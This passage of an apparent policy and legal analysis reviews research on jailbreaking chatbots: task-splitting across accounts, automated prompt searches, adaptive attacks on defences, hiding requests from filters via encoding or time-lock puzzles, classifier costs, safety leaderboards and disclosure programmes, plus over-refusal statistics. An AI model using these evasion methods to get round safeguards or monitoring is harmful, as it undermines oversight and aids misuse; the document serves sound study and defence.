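The technique has two versions, which call for different defences. In one, the user puts all the pieces in a single prompt and has the model recombine them. Recent models had become quite resistant to an attack of this type in Xu and colleagues' benchmark. It succeeded in 3 per cent of attempts or fewer on o1-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, but in about half of attempts on DeepSeek-v3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. Because the whole request is in the prompt, a good classifier has a chance of finding it.

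In the other version, the user spreads the pieces over separate conversations, accounts or companies. No single request is harmful, so neither refusal training nor a classifier would stop it. The only effective defence is monitoring that examines many interactions together, such as Anthropic's summaries, and it works only if the company can tell that the requests come from the same person. If the pieces went to rival chatbots, no company would see all of them.

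Splitting also requires knowledge of the subject, which the other methods don't. The user has to know which pieces the task needs, which of them look innocent and how to assemble them. Someone who could do that for a dangerous weapon would already know a good deal about it. This is less of an obstacle in computer crime, because the operators can write a program to hand out the pieces and collect the results.

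### Machine-optimised text

An attacker can have a program search for a jailbreak instead of writing one by hand. The program tries many variations and keeps those that bring the model closer to answering. The resulting text can work even when it is meaningless to a human reader, which is an example of the lack of robustness that Peláez-González and colleagues describe.

Some searches for jailbreak prompts need the model's internal numbers, which outsiders have only for models with downloadable weights. However, an attacker can sometimes find a prompt on one model and use it on another. Other searches need only the chatbot's replies. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, run on a small open model, the most demanding search used about 444,000 tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, and took 11 minutes. The least demanding handmade method used fewer than 900 tokens and took 15 seconds.

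The same search succeeded in at least 91 per cent of attempts on four older models, and in 5 per cent or fewer on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Max. Newer training evidently helped, but age isn't the whole explanation, because the search still worked at least 95 per cent of the time on DeepSeek-v3 and on a large Qwen model from 2025. Zhu and colleagues confirmed that one automated search method can also evade the classifiers Anthropic uses in its products, with almost no loss in answer quality.

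An automated search usually fails many times before it succeeds, so a company that watches accounts for long runs of blocked, nearly identical requests can interrupt it in time, unless the attacker spreads the search over many accounts. Repetition alone improves an attacker's odds.

Finding a trigger prompt by machine takes programming skill, but users may not need that skill to try one that has already been found. Giarrusso and colleagues let their students try triggers that other researchers had found this way. These had the highest success rate in the study, 23.5 per cent, although only 51 conversations used them.

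### Who tries to jailbreak chatbots, and how often it works

In a mid-2024 survey of 906 UK adults who used a chatbot at least once a week, over a quarter said they had tried to get it to produce something it had at first refused (Grosse and Ebert, 2025, *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*). Almost equal numbers said they did it for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to get specific information. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and another said the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request.

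The survey question was broad enough to include anyone who reworded a request after a refusal, and the researchers doubt that "jailbreaking" is the right word for most of what it covered. The question also covered all attempts, whether or not they succeeded.

Paid testers are a much smaller group but produce some of the strongest jailbreaks. Most of the 28 jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues' study came from experienced testers, including outsiders who reported flaws through Anthropic's reward programme and specialists at the British and American governments' AI institutes. They work almost exactly as a criminal would, but with a different purpose and a different use for the results. MLCommons withholds the exact prompts it uses in its test, partly because publishing them would help attackers and partly because developers could train their models to pass the test without making them safer.

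Criminals do not necessarily use the most advanced methods. The attackers in Anthropic's two cases used false context and, in one case, task-splitting. A criminal can also buy access to a chatbot that somebody else has jailbroken. The developer may then see only the seller's account, and the buyer may never write a suspicious prompt. Surveys of ordinary users and public collections of conversations are unlikely to reveal the size of this trade.

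The largest study of real conversations suggests that most jailbreak attempts are unsophisticated. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) draws on 2.2 million conversations from public collections, including two hacker-conference events where people set out to break models. In a sample compared on measures such as vocabulary, readability and repetition, jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary chat. The text of a prompt is an imperfect measure of the effort behind it, since someone may spend hours finding one short sentence that works. Still, the finding fits the students' results, in which simple stories and roles worked better than ciphers.

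Creo and colleagues counted a jailbreak as successful when software rated both the user's messages and the chatbot's replies as toxic. By that definition, 36,288 conversations, or 1.6 per cent, were successful jailbreaks. In twice as many, only the user's messages were toxic. These counts are a poor measure of help with crime, because toxic text includes insults and sexual content, while a polite but very dangerous question about poison would count as normal. In the collection with dates, toxic replies became less common after June 2023 while users' messages stayed about as toxic, which suggests the models had improved.

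Jailbreak attempts are common and some work, but these studies can't be used to estimate how many people have used a jailbreak to commit a crime. Researchers would need to connect conversations with what users did afterwards, and only the companies and the police have much of that information.

### What the method shows about intent and effort

The method a user chose to get past the safeguards is better evidence that they meant to defeat them than that they meant to commit a crime. A paid tester may use the most aggressive method available and harm no one, whereas the man accused of the Florida State University shooting appears to have asked his questions plainly. A court would need other evidence, such as purchases or a chosen target, to conclude that a user who jailbroke a chatbot intended the crime.

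Some methods are stronger evidence than others that a user meant to get past the safeguards. A fictional setting is weak evidence unless the user isn't writing fiction and drops the story once the chatbot answers. Using a cipher is harder to explain innocently, but using a foreign language is not suspicious when it is the user's own. Thousands of nearly identical automated requests show a deliberate search for a weakness. The main innocent explanation is research, which the user should be able to document.

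Whether escalation or splitting shows intent depends more on the surrounding record. A user who met several refusals and kept returning to the same goal by different routes is unlikely to have drifted there by accident. When a task is split, the separate requests may prove nothing until investigators find the assembled result on the user's computer. The requests are then good evidence of planning, because the user must have had the whole in mind to ask for the parts.

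The method also affects how far the developer can rely on the user's effort as a defence. If the user only had to add a sentence saying the request was for a novel, a victim can argue that the company should have expected such an obvious trick. The company's defence would be stronger if the user had needed weeks of automated searching to find a prompt that worked. Testing is needed to establish how much effort a particular product requires, but the chat log should at least show how many attempts the user made.

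Copied jailbreaks complicate the argument, because a user can take less than a minute to copy a prompt that someone else may have worked on for weeks. Investigators should therefore search online for the same wording and establish when it first appeared. If the prompt had been circulating for months before the crime, the user probably did little to develop it, and the developer had months to find and block it.

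## Why safeguards are hard to make robust

A developer can usually block a jailbreak prompt it knows about, but stopping prompts that nobody has written yet is much harder. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (Helm, Liu and Yang, 2026) describes the contest as asymmetric, because the developer must anticipate many kinds of attack while the attacker needs only one prompt that works. A developer facing a lawsuit will probably make the same point, so it matters which parts of the difficulty are beyond its control and which result from its own choices.

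### How shallow refusal can be

Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the internal activity that makes it refuse. Arditi and colleagues (2024) traced refusal to a single "direction", a pattern of numbers in the model's internal activity. Removing the pattern led models to answer harmful requests, and adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) revisits this work.

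Joad and colleagues found this account incomplete. They compared 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, of requests too vague to answer and of tasks a chatbot can't perform, and many of the patterns differed clearly from one another. But strengthening any of them had nearly the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of pattern mainly affected how the model phrased the refusal.

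Other researchers have found that refusal depends on very few parts of a model. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) cites one study that traced it to 50 attention heads, the components that carry information between words, and another that got past the safeguards by changing a single neuron. It also cites Qi and colleagues (2025), who described safety training as only a few tokens deep. A model writes its answer one token at a time, and the training may mainly affect the first few. If a prompt gets the model to start as though it will help, the training does little to make it refuse later in the answer.

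Users of a commercial chatbot can't edit its neurons, so experiments that do this apply most directly to models with downloadable weights. But prompts also affect the mechanism behind refusal, and because refusal depends on so little of the model, an attacker doesn't have to change much. Chua and colleagues found that a false persona can suppress the refusal pattern while the model still represents the request as harmful.

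### Attackers who adapt to the defence

Developers often test a safeguard on a fixed collection of known jailbreaks. A good score may mean only that the safeguard blocks those attacks, especially if its designers used similar ones to build it. A real attacker who is refused changes the prompt and tries again.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences, attacking each with a method chosen to suit it. Some defences added protective instructions to the prompt or trained the model on known attacks. Others put a separate filter around the model or ran a hidden check that a planted instruction would disturb.

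The researchers used automated searches and also held an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

The original evaluations of most of the defences reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Two defences that added instructions to the prompt let through as few as 1 per cent of a standard set of attacks but more than 95 per cent of the adaptive ones. Of the two defences aimed mainly at jailbreaks, one failed against the adaptive attacks 98 per cent of the time and the other every time. Three of the four filters failed more than 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth failed 71 per cent of the time. On a selected subset of the tests, at least one human competitor succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent.

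The experiment favoured the attackers in several ways. They had plenty of computing power, and the program attacking the filters could see each filter's confidence score, which a public chatbot would not normally reveal. Because 500 people worked on the same problem, their success is a poor guide to what one teenager could do. Most of the defences were also designed to stop prompt injection rather than jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues say they did not study how hard each defence was to break, and they still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers. Their results are strong evidence that a safeguard can score well on a fixed test without being robust, but only weak evidence that an ordinary criminal could have defeated it.

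Testing a model under one system prompt can give a misleading picture of how well it resists the same jailbreak under another. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran identical jailbreaks on seven small open models, changing only the system prompt to give the model a personality such as conscientious or outgoing. On one model, the success rate of one attack rose from 2 to 58 per cent. With another combination of model and attack, it fell from 54 to 2 per cent. At least one of the five personalities made the model easier to jailbreak in 18 of the 21 combinations. None of the personalities made the models answer harmful requests that came without a jailbreak.

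The models tested were older and much smaller than today's commercial ones, so the effect may not be the same size in current models. The practical problem remains, because integrators write their own system prompts. If a bank tells a chatbot to be warm and conscientious, the developer's published test results may no longer apply to the bank's service, and possibly neither company has tested the model with that prompt.

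Testing every combination in full would be expensive, but developers can screen for the weak ones with far less testing. Helm and colleagues compared how 79 models answered a small set of test prompts. They could identify the most vulnerable quarter fairly accurately from the similarity of each model's answers to those of models already tested, using about 98 per cent fewer prompts than a full evaluation. A company that says it could not afford to test every combination may still have to explain why it did not screen them.

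### Repeated attempts

A chatbot's answers are partly random, so a user can sometimes get past its safeguards just by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has a 0.5 per cent chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who makes 200 attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰).

If the company bans the user after 20 failed attempts, the user has only about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding before the ban. Better refusal training that halved the chance per attempt, without a ban, would help much less in this example, leaving the user a 39 per cent chance over 200 attempts. But a user who can open ten accounts and make 20 attempts on each again has a 63 per cent chance, so the ban's value depends on whether the company can recognise a returning user.

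Real attempts don't all have the same chance of success. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) studied repeated attempts on small open models and found that some requests were much harder to get answered than others. If half of all requests have a 1 per cent chance per attempt and the other half have none, the average is 0.5 per cent, but 200 attempts at each would succeed for only about 43 per cent of requests. Applying the average to every request therefore overstates how often persistence works across a mixed set, and understates it for the easy ones. Skilled users also learn from each refusal, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed.

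### Finding rare harm among ordinary conversations

Suppose a company handles a billion conversations, of which 1 in 100,000 is harmful. Its classifier catches 95 per cent of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. Even with that accuracy, most of the flags will be wrong, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones.

| | Conversations | Flagged |
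|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10,000 | 9,500 |
| Harmless | 999,990,000 | 999,990 |
| Total | 1,000,000,000 | 1,009,490 |

Only about 0.94 per cent of the flags are correct, because harmless conversations so outnumber harmful ones that even a tiny error rate produces a million false alarms. At two minutes per flag, reading them all would take one person nearly 34,000 hours, or about 17 years of full-time work. The classifier would also miss 500 harmful conversations.

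A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it kept 95 per cent of the correct flags and only 1 per cent of the false ones, about 19,000 flags would remain and nearly half would be correct. The company would then miss 975 harmful conversations instead of 500. These figures assume that the two checks make different mistakes. If both react to the same alarming words, the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

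The harm from a false alarm depends on how the company responds. Blocking one answer by mistake is a nuisance, but reporting a million innocent customers to the police would be indefensible. Because so many flags can be false, an automated flag alone is poor evidence that a company knew a user was dangerous. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees had read the flagged material and debated what to do, so the company was in a very different position from one with a million unread flags.

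### Refusing harmless requests

The simplest way to block more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of every kind. Nguyen and colleagues trained three small open models in three ways: on good answers to imitate, on answers that included reasoning about whether the request was safe, and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. These were the results for Google's Gemma-2-9B before and after each kind of training.

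| Training | Jailbreaks that succeeded | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1% | 0.4% |
| Imitating answers | 44.2% | 36.0% |
| Answers with reasoning | 38.6% | 0.8% |
| Preferred and rejected answers | 3.4% | 31.6% |

The version that resisted jailbreaks best refused nearly a third of the harmless requests. These requests were chosen to look dangerous, so refusal rates would be far lower in ordinary use. Training with reasoning largely avoided such refusals on Gemma, but Meta's Llama model refused 42.8 per cent of the harmless requests after the same training. No method spread the refusal mechanism across the model while preserving its general ability and keeping its behaviour correctable by small edits. The preference method used a somewhat different set of training examples, which may explain part of its result.

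Some over-refusal comes from how developers write their training examples. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the standard refusal sentence from the explanation that follows it, and finds that the refusal sentence contributes significantly to false refusals. Models can learn to associate that sentence with superficial cues, such as an alarming word, instead of with the meaning of the request. Developers can reduce these errors with better examples.

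Better examples don't help when the same information has both good and bad uses. A nurse and a poisoner may both ask which medicines are dangerous together, and the correct answer is the same for both. A programmer needs to know how an attack works to protect a system against it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that safety-trained models refuse too many requests in this kind of defensive work, including malware analysis. No classifier can tell two users apart by their words if they write the same thing. The developer has to help both, help neither, or find out more about who is asking.

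Refusing to answer a question that both a nurse and a poisoner might ask can do more harm than it prevents. If the information is in any library, refusal delays the poisoner by a few minutes but deprives the nurse of a useful tool. The case for refusing is much stronger when the information is hard to find and could help someone kill many people, because few honest users need it and a single mistake could be catastrophic. A developer can therefore reasonably set different thresholds for nerve agents and household chemicals, but should be able to explain them.

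### What the impossibility proofs show

Some computer scientists have proved that, under certain assumptions, a complete safeguard is impossible. How far their results apply to a real chatbot depends on whether it meets those assumptions.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

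P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the share of the bad part before the user has typed anything. A sentence that the bad part would be more likely to produce shifts the balance towards it. If the two parts are different enough, each such sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad part by at least about e^β on average, where β measures the difference. A prompt of the following length, in sentences, is then enough to make the whole model behave almost as badly as P₋ alone:

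(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

The remaining symbol, ε, is how far the result may fall short of fully bad behaviour. Training would remove the behaviour permanently only if it reduced α to zero. The length of the prompt depends on the logarithm of α, so training that makes the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they studied, so this would add less than a sentence and a half.

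The researchers also tried the method on a Llama 2 chat model. They trained a second copy to make disagreeable statements and fed its text to the original, which began to behave the same way after about three sentences. But it is easier to make a model disagreeable than to get accurate instructions from it for something it may never have learned. The proof also assumes that the model's weights stay fixed and that the user can write a long enough prompt. It covers only the model, not other safeguards such as a classifier that blocks the answer or a company that closes the account.

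*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) examines filters that judge what a text means. Its first argument uses Rice's theorem, a result in computer science that no general procedure can correctly determine what every program will do. A filter therefore can't reliably identify every harmful program. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealised machines with unlimited memory, but virus scanners show that the problem is hard on real computers too.

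Glukhov and colleagues' second argument is that if a model can apply any code the user describes and the filter sees only the encoded answer, any harmless-looking text might be a harmful answer in disguise. The filter would then have to allow everything or block everything. Real models make mistakes with complicated codes, and a filter that also reads the user's request may detect the code being set up. But a user can still get past the filter by splitting a harmful task into harmless requests. They therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

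In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that an attacker can hide a harmful request from a filter that is much faster than the model it protects. Companies want fast filters because running a second full-sized model on every prompt would be expensive. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which seals a message quickly but takes a set amount of computation to open, with no shortcut. The attacker seals a harmful request in the puzzle and hides it in the word choices of an ordinary-looking prompt. The model has time to open the puzzle and follow the request, but the filter doesn't. The filter also can't reject prompts that contain a puzzle, because it can't tell them from innocent ones.

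The result depends on such puzzles existing, which most cryptographers believe but nobody has proved. It also depends on a model that Ball and colleagues built and describe as contrived, since it solves the puzzle and follows the instructions inside. A second proof shows that a filter that checks the answer can fail even if it has more computing power than the model, but only where the harm is very hard to recognise, as it might be in a complex business plan with a concealed effect. Ball and colleagues conclude that a developer can't guarantee safety with filters that have no access to the model's internal workings.

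None of these proofs shows how many hours or how much skill an attack would take, or whether the resulting answer would be any good. By their standard, a safeguard that takes an expert a month to defeat is as imperfect as one that a child can defeat in a minute. A developer can therefore cite the proofs to argue that no safeguard could have been perfect, but they don't help if the safeguard failed against an obvious trick.

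### What better classifiers have achieved

Running costs limit which safeguards developers are willing to deploy. Xu and colleagues point out that safety training has to be repeated for each model, while many other defences run extra models, or the same model several times, for every request. Anthropic's work on classifiers shows that a company can reduce both this expense and the number of false refusals.

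In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the classifiers should allow and block. For chemistry, it allowed explanations of school-level topics and blocked help with obtaining restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training wrote examples of allowed and blocked content, and the researchers produced more by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. They used these examples to train one classifier to read prompts and another to check the answer as the model wrote it, so that the system could stop an answer partway through.

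Anthropic invited 405 people to break a prototype safeguard and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 actively took part, trying to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. After an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, nobody had found a single jailbreak that got answers to all ten in even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six, using several jailbreaks.

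The prototype achieved this partly by refusing about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, too much for any commercial product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7 per cent. In an automated test, it blocked more than 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14 per cent for the model without classifiers. But the human testers spent their 3,000 hours attacking the prototype, so their results don't show how well the improved version would resist human attackers.

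A year later the company closed much of that gap. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first showed that attackers could still get past the earlier pair of classifiers by scattering a request through other text or by having the model disguise its answer. They replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the prompt, which makes these disguises easier to detect. This worked better but took 50% more computation, so they added a lightweight first check that passes only suspicious conversations to the classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe that reads the protected model's internal activity. The model already produces this activity while writing its answer, so the probe adds almost no computation.

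The table compares the four designs, with computing power shown relative to what the earlier pair of classifiers used. A jailbreak counts as serious if it got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Computing cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier pair | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
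| Single classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Testers spent about 1,736 hours on the final design and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. The large fall in cost is clear, but the gain in security over the earlier pair is less certain because testers made fewer attempts on the final design. At the earlier pair's rate, the 198,000 attempts on the final design would have produced three or four serious jailbreaks on average, and chance alone would produce one or none about 12 per cent of the time.

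Whether a universal jailbreak is found also depends on who is looking. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design without the probe, though they needed automated tools and considerable effort. Zhu and colleagues later found that an automated search could also evade the classifiers in Anthropic's products. These classifiers have made a serious jailbreak in their domain difficult for most people, but not impossible. All the figures come from Anthropic, which sells the protected models, but the successes are more credible because it also published the failures.

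Because of this progress, a developer can no longer easily argue that a strong classifier for weapons of mass harm would be too expensive to run or would make the product useless. A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent means 500,000 blocked exchanges in every billion, but that is a small drawback compared with the benefit of protection against a chemical attack.

The same method would be harder to apply to the violent cases, because millions of people own guns, whereas few have an innocent need for detailed help with a nerve agent. A classifier strict enough to stop the questions in the Florida case would probably refuse many gun owners too, unless it took into account what else the user had written.

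## Judging whether a developer's safeguards and response were adequate

Anthropic's classifiers show how well a developer can guard against requests for help with weapons, but not whether another company's chatbot had adequate safeguards when someone misused it. An assessor has to measure that chatbot's safeguards and compare them with what other companies were using at the time. How the company responded after learning of a weakness or a dangerous user also matters.

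### What the usual measurements miss

Most tests report an attack success rate, the share of jailbreak attempts that produce a harmful answer. This figure depends heavily on which attacks the testers chose, so a company could truthfully quote very different rates for the same model. Cisco, which sells security products, tested 15 models with single messages and again with conversations in which the attacker could respond to a refusal. Success rates ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 per cent for single messages and from 7.89 to 88.30 per cent for conversations, and the models' ranking changed. The rates for Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Grok 4.1 were each more than 54 percentage points higher in conversations, while the rates for three Amazon models were lower.

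A failure rate per attempt also understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives Google's Gemini 4 Neon a 5.7 per cent chance of failing against one attempt to get help with chemical weapons, compared with 1.4 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries on Neon and about 50 on Astra. Astra is clearly the harder target, but an attacker could make 50 tries in an afternoon.

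A chatbot could achieve an attack success rate of zero by refusing every request, but nobody would use it. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that also gives models credit for answering harmless requests. An assessor needs to know both how often attacks succeed and how often the model answers harmless requests, because a developer accused of weak safeguards may reply that stricter ones would have made the product useless.

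Another approach is to measure how much time or money a tester needs to find a universal jailbreak. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has measured time. In *State of Jailbreaks*, an older talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that testers had broken every system they tried, but that the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). Davies concluded that the gains came from engineering, which implies that a developer can't expect safeguards to improve merely because its models become more capable.

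Search time measures only how long the first attacker needs to find a jailbreak. Even if that takes an expert seven hours, the safeguard offers little protection once somebody posts the prompt on a forum, because others can copy it.

Testers also measure a jailbreak's breadth, the share of harmful requests it gets the model to answer. Breadth matters most for a project such as building a chemical weapon, which requires answers to many questions. A simpler crime may require only one answer, which could have come from a jailbreak too narrow to appear in the test results.

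Speed of repair is the measure that most directly reflects a company's conduct. But the time is normally counted from when the company learns of the jailbreak, and criminals may have been using it for months by then. A quick repair can also block the reported wording but leave the underlying weakness. The measure hardly applies to models with downloadable weights. FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests AI safeguards, points out in *Security Stress Test*, its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that a developer can't patch copies it has already released.

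These measurements don't show how much the model could help an attacker once it complied. In July 2026 the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model. NIST, the US standards agency that includes CAISI, reports that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits, code that takes advantage of software flaws. But Kimi K3 was much less capable than its strongest rivals. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. The same gap in safeguards would be more dangerous in a stronger model, but a model that reaches step 17 still gives a great deal of help to someone who couldn't have completed the first step alone.

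### The AI Security Leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI compared four companies' leading models by using the same collection of attacks on each (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, *AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The researchers assembled 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, mostly adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. Some blocks disguise the harmful request, and others add something around it, such as a persona. Of the more than 100 million possible combinations, the researchers drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced tester put together 500 more from the blocks that tend to work.

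The harmful requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive and cyber threats, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. Half were technical requests with little innocent use, which outside experts had reviewed, and the other half were openly harmful. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, they tried it on 24 others, and they tested the combinations that passed that round on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75 per cent of the requests in a domain.

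| Model | Found among 1,000 random combinations | Found among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The expert didn't tailor the combinations to either model, but more than three quarters worked on Grok 4.5, from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and nearly half worked on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone with moderate experience of jailbreaking could therefore have jailbroken both models, and a user with no experience but the right software could have done so by chance.

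The true numbers may be higher. The researchers used software to grade the answers and checked it against human judgement on 600 of them. It wrongly counted 2.3 per cent of failed attempts as successes but missed 23.6 per cent of successful ones. The miss rate was highest in biology, at a third, and biology was also the domain where the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain tested, but the paper reports no universal biology jailbreak for that model by either method.

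The $58 price is the researchers' spending on the search divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, but a criminal needs only one. Timm and colleagues therefore also estimated what an attacker would pay to find and confirm a single jailbreak, counting near-duplicates as less than separate finds. For Grok 4.5, the estimates range from $102 for chemistry to $206 for cyber, and for Gemini 3.1 Pro from $307 to $581, leaving out biology. In the launch statement, cyber is Grok's weakest domain, at $24, but by the second method it is the most expensive of the four domains in which the search succeeded. The ranking of the companies is the same under both methods, so it is much safer to rely on than any dollar figure.

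Both methods assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and neither accounts for the company closing the attacker's account partway through the search.

The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are impressive but don't rule out working jailbreaks. Zero successes in 1,000 random draws is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to about 3 in 1,000, or 300,000 working jailbreaks in a pool of 100 million combinations. The expert's 500 failures make such a high number less likely. The researchers also left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which are often the most effective against strong safeguards. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) mentions a universal jailbreak that did get help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

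### Whether rivals' defences are a fair yardstick

FAR.AI used the same tests to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. To meet it, a developer must have reasonable, up-to-date safeguards that stop any known or easily found combination of the listed techniques from reliably getting usable help with weapons of mass harm or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues say that failing shows the developer lacks protection that competitors already use and have described publicly, though passing doesn't make a model secure.

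This comparison rebuts a developer's most obvious excuse, that nobody could have done better. Anthropic deployed its classifiers with a model in May 2025, and OpenAI deployed layered defences with its ChatGPT Agent that July. A rival releasing a flagship model in July 2026 had at least a year to copy the approach. By then the approach also required much less computation, as Cunningham and colleagues had reported that January.

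Having fewer staff is a weak excuse for poor safeguards if a company can afford to train a model capable of helping with chemical weapons. Anthropic says it moved staff from other teams in the month before Fable 5's launch to double the number of researchers and engineers working on its cyber safeguards. A start-up couldn't do that, but neither of the companies that did badly on the leaderboard is a start-up. An integrator has a stronger excuse, because it has no access to the model's internal activity and depends on the developer for many of the recommended defences.

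Copying a rival's safeguards may also mean copying their side effects, and a company could reasonably decide that its less capable model doesn't need a safety margin as wide as Fable 5's. The standard partly allows for this, because it specifies attacks a model should withstand but only recommends ways to withstand them. But it sets no limit on how many harmless requests a model may refuse, so a developer could meet the standard by making its chatbot much less useful.

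Comparing a developer with its rivals also sets a standard no higher than that of the best rival. If every company had neglected a danger, each could point to the others. This is a problem for violence, which the leaderboard doesn't cover. Timm and colleagues wanted technical requests that would be harmful whatever the user's stated purpose. A request for a gun to shoot a crowd, for example, didn't qualify, because without the purpose it is an ordinary question about getting a gun. This is sensible test design, but it excludes almost everything the man accused of the Florida State University shooting is known to have asked.

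Failing the Minimal Standard is strong evidence that safeguards were inadequate when the model is a hosted flagship and the crime involves weapons of mass harm or hacking. It is weaker evidence for less capable models, and passing or failing is almost irrelevant to a shooting. FAR.AI tests models for many of the leading developers before release, so it has working relationships with some of the companies it ranks, but it publishes enough of its method for others to dispute the results.

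### How researchers report jailbreaks

It matters whether outsiders can report weaknesses, because a company can't fix one it doesn't know about. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both work with researchers testing AI safeguards, describe a patchy system. OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes that pay for jailbreaks concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To take part, a researcher must be admitted to the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the finding by criteria the researcher can't see, and the researcher may not publish it without the company's consent. Anthropic's terms apply this restriction even to jailbreaks it has already fixed.

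Some secrecy is necessary, because publishing a working jailbreak for chemical weapons before the company has fixed it makes it available to criminals. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept this, but they object that the secrecy agreements have no end date and may even prevent a researcher from warning a second company whose model has the same weakness. Under the older practice for software flaws, researchers kept quiet for a few months while the company worked on a repair, then published their findings.

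Anthropic has since opened a separate programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 that comes closer to this practice. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, though Anthropic doesn't pay for findings. Submitters can also tell other affected companies, and can publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, where they have such programmes at all. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on feedback buttons inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could report a single bad answer but not describe a jailbreak method. They also dispute that fixes always require long-term work, since a developer can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

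In October 2025, Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to the email address that SpaceXAI tells researchers to use for such reports. The message included screenshots with redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. This is one researcher's account, and the company may have acted on the message without answering it. Nine months later, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 had the worst results on FAR.AI's leaderboard.

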